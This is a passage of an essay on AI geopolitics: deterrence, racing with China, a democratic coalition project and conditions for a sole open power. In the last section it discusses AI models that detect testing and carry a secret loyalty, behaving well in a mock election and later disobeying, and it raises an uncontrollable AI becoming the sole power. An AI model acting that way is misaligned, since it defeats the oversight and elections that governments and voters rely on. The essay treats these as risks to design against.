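Others want to keep several competing powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A country that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a gentler approach, spreading data centres and the chip industry across many democracies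 and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Deterrence works only if each side can tell how far the other has got, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A government that guessed wrong might start a war over a project years from success.

Rendall and his co-authors think racing to superintelligence is dangerous for everyone. The United States might lose, and fear of losing could lead either side to attack first or to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Developers in a hurry may also build an AI that nobody can control. That AI would then be the sole power, and neither elections nor foreign armies could remove it. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is yet bent on racing, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so.

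The United States may also not have to choose so starkly between racing and letting China win. Suppose American companies held back each new model for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. This conclusion relies on rough estimates of how much Chinese labs learn from American ones, and it would be weaker if Chinese labs made more of their own discoveries.

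Forethought tentatively favours a joint project under a coalition of democratic governments. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so none could take over by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and a credible promise that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Forethought would not give everyone in the world a vote. It thinks the United States would refuse, and it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

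Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. That seems right for avoiding tyranny but is less convincing for correcting errors, because the people outside the coalition would be most likely to notice when it was harming them. For example, the British Parliament voted for the opium war in 1840, even though it represented far more than one person.

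A joint project would have more internal checks than the United States alone. But its supporters admit that a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain and most of the world's military power would also be harder for outsiders to restrain.

Forethought's model for how such a project might begin is Intelsat, which ran the first international network of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 under temporary rules that gave the American member a majority of the votes. They agreed to negotiate permanent rules later, and when these came into force in 1973 the Americans lost their majority. It is a good example of a dominant country giving up control on schedule. However, France and Germany were by then building their own satellite, so the Americans had reason to keep their partners happy, whereas a coalition without rivals would be bound only by its promise to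 give up control.

### Four conditions for a sole open power

A country or coalition that might become a sole power could test itself while it still has rivals. Foreign governments and journalists could then see its failures, and people could still leave. At least four conditions seem necessary, and each could fail even if its leaders meant well.

Voters must be able to remove their rulers, so when a government loses an election, every police, military and administrative AI should take orders from the new government and refuse orders from the old one. Officials could test this by staging a mock election in which the losing president orders the army to stay loyal to him, and letting the opposition's own experts watch how the systems respond. But Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading AI models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model with a secret loyalty might behave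 correctly in the rehearsal and disobey the new government after a real election. The systems would also need a way to determine who had won. If they relied on an electoral commission, a president could stay in power by corrupting the commission, as governments in many countries already do, without tampering with the AI.

The state should make no commitment that later voters cannot undo. Its treaties and founding rules would expire unless each generation renewed them, and it would delay physically irreversible steps, such as granting other star systems to whoever reached them first. The requirement to hold elections would have to be an exception, because voters who could abolish elections could make everything else permanent. Expiry dates also do not reliably end an arrangement, because the people who gain from it usually have a large say in whether it continues. Britain introduced its modern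 income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. Some acts cannot be given an expiry date. For example, a government that created a billion digital people could not decently delete them when the law ran out.

Control of computing and of force should be divided among several parties. Different members of a union could own the data centres, make the chips and command the robots, so that a would-be dictator would need help from people with no reason to give it. This is close to Deudney's idea of a union whose members restrain one another. Suppose a plotter needs three separate forces and has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting each. If the chances are independent, he gets all three about once in 8,000 attempts. But if all three forces run copies of the same model, one secret loyalty in that model gives him all of them, and his chance is back to 5 per cent.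 The forces therefore need separately built AI systems as well as separate commanders. Dividing control could also protect a wrong, as it protected slavery in the United States before 1861.

People must be able to dissent and to escape those they have offended. Under a sole power, dissidents would have no foreign country to flee to, so some regions would need the right to refuse to hand over fugitives and enough force to back the refusal. These regions could also keep archives that the central government could not edit and run AI systems that it had not trained. Massachusetts had much of this autonomy in 1850, and Congress still overrode it with the Fugitive Slave Act. AI would make fugitives easier to track, because cameras and software can follow everyone at once. The central government might not even need to pursue its critics if it could design most of the next generation to approve of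 the status quo. It could then let the few remaining dissidents publish whatever they liked.
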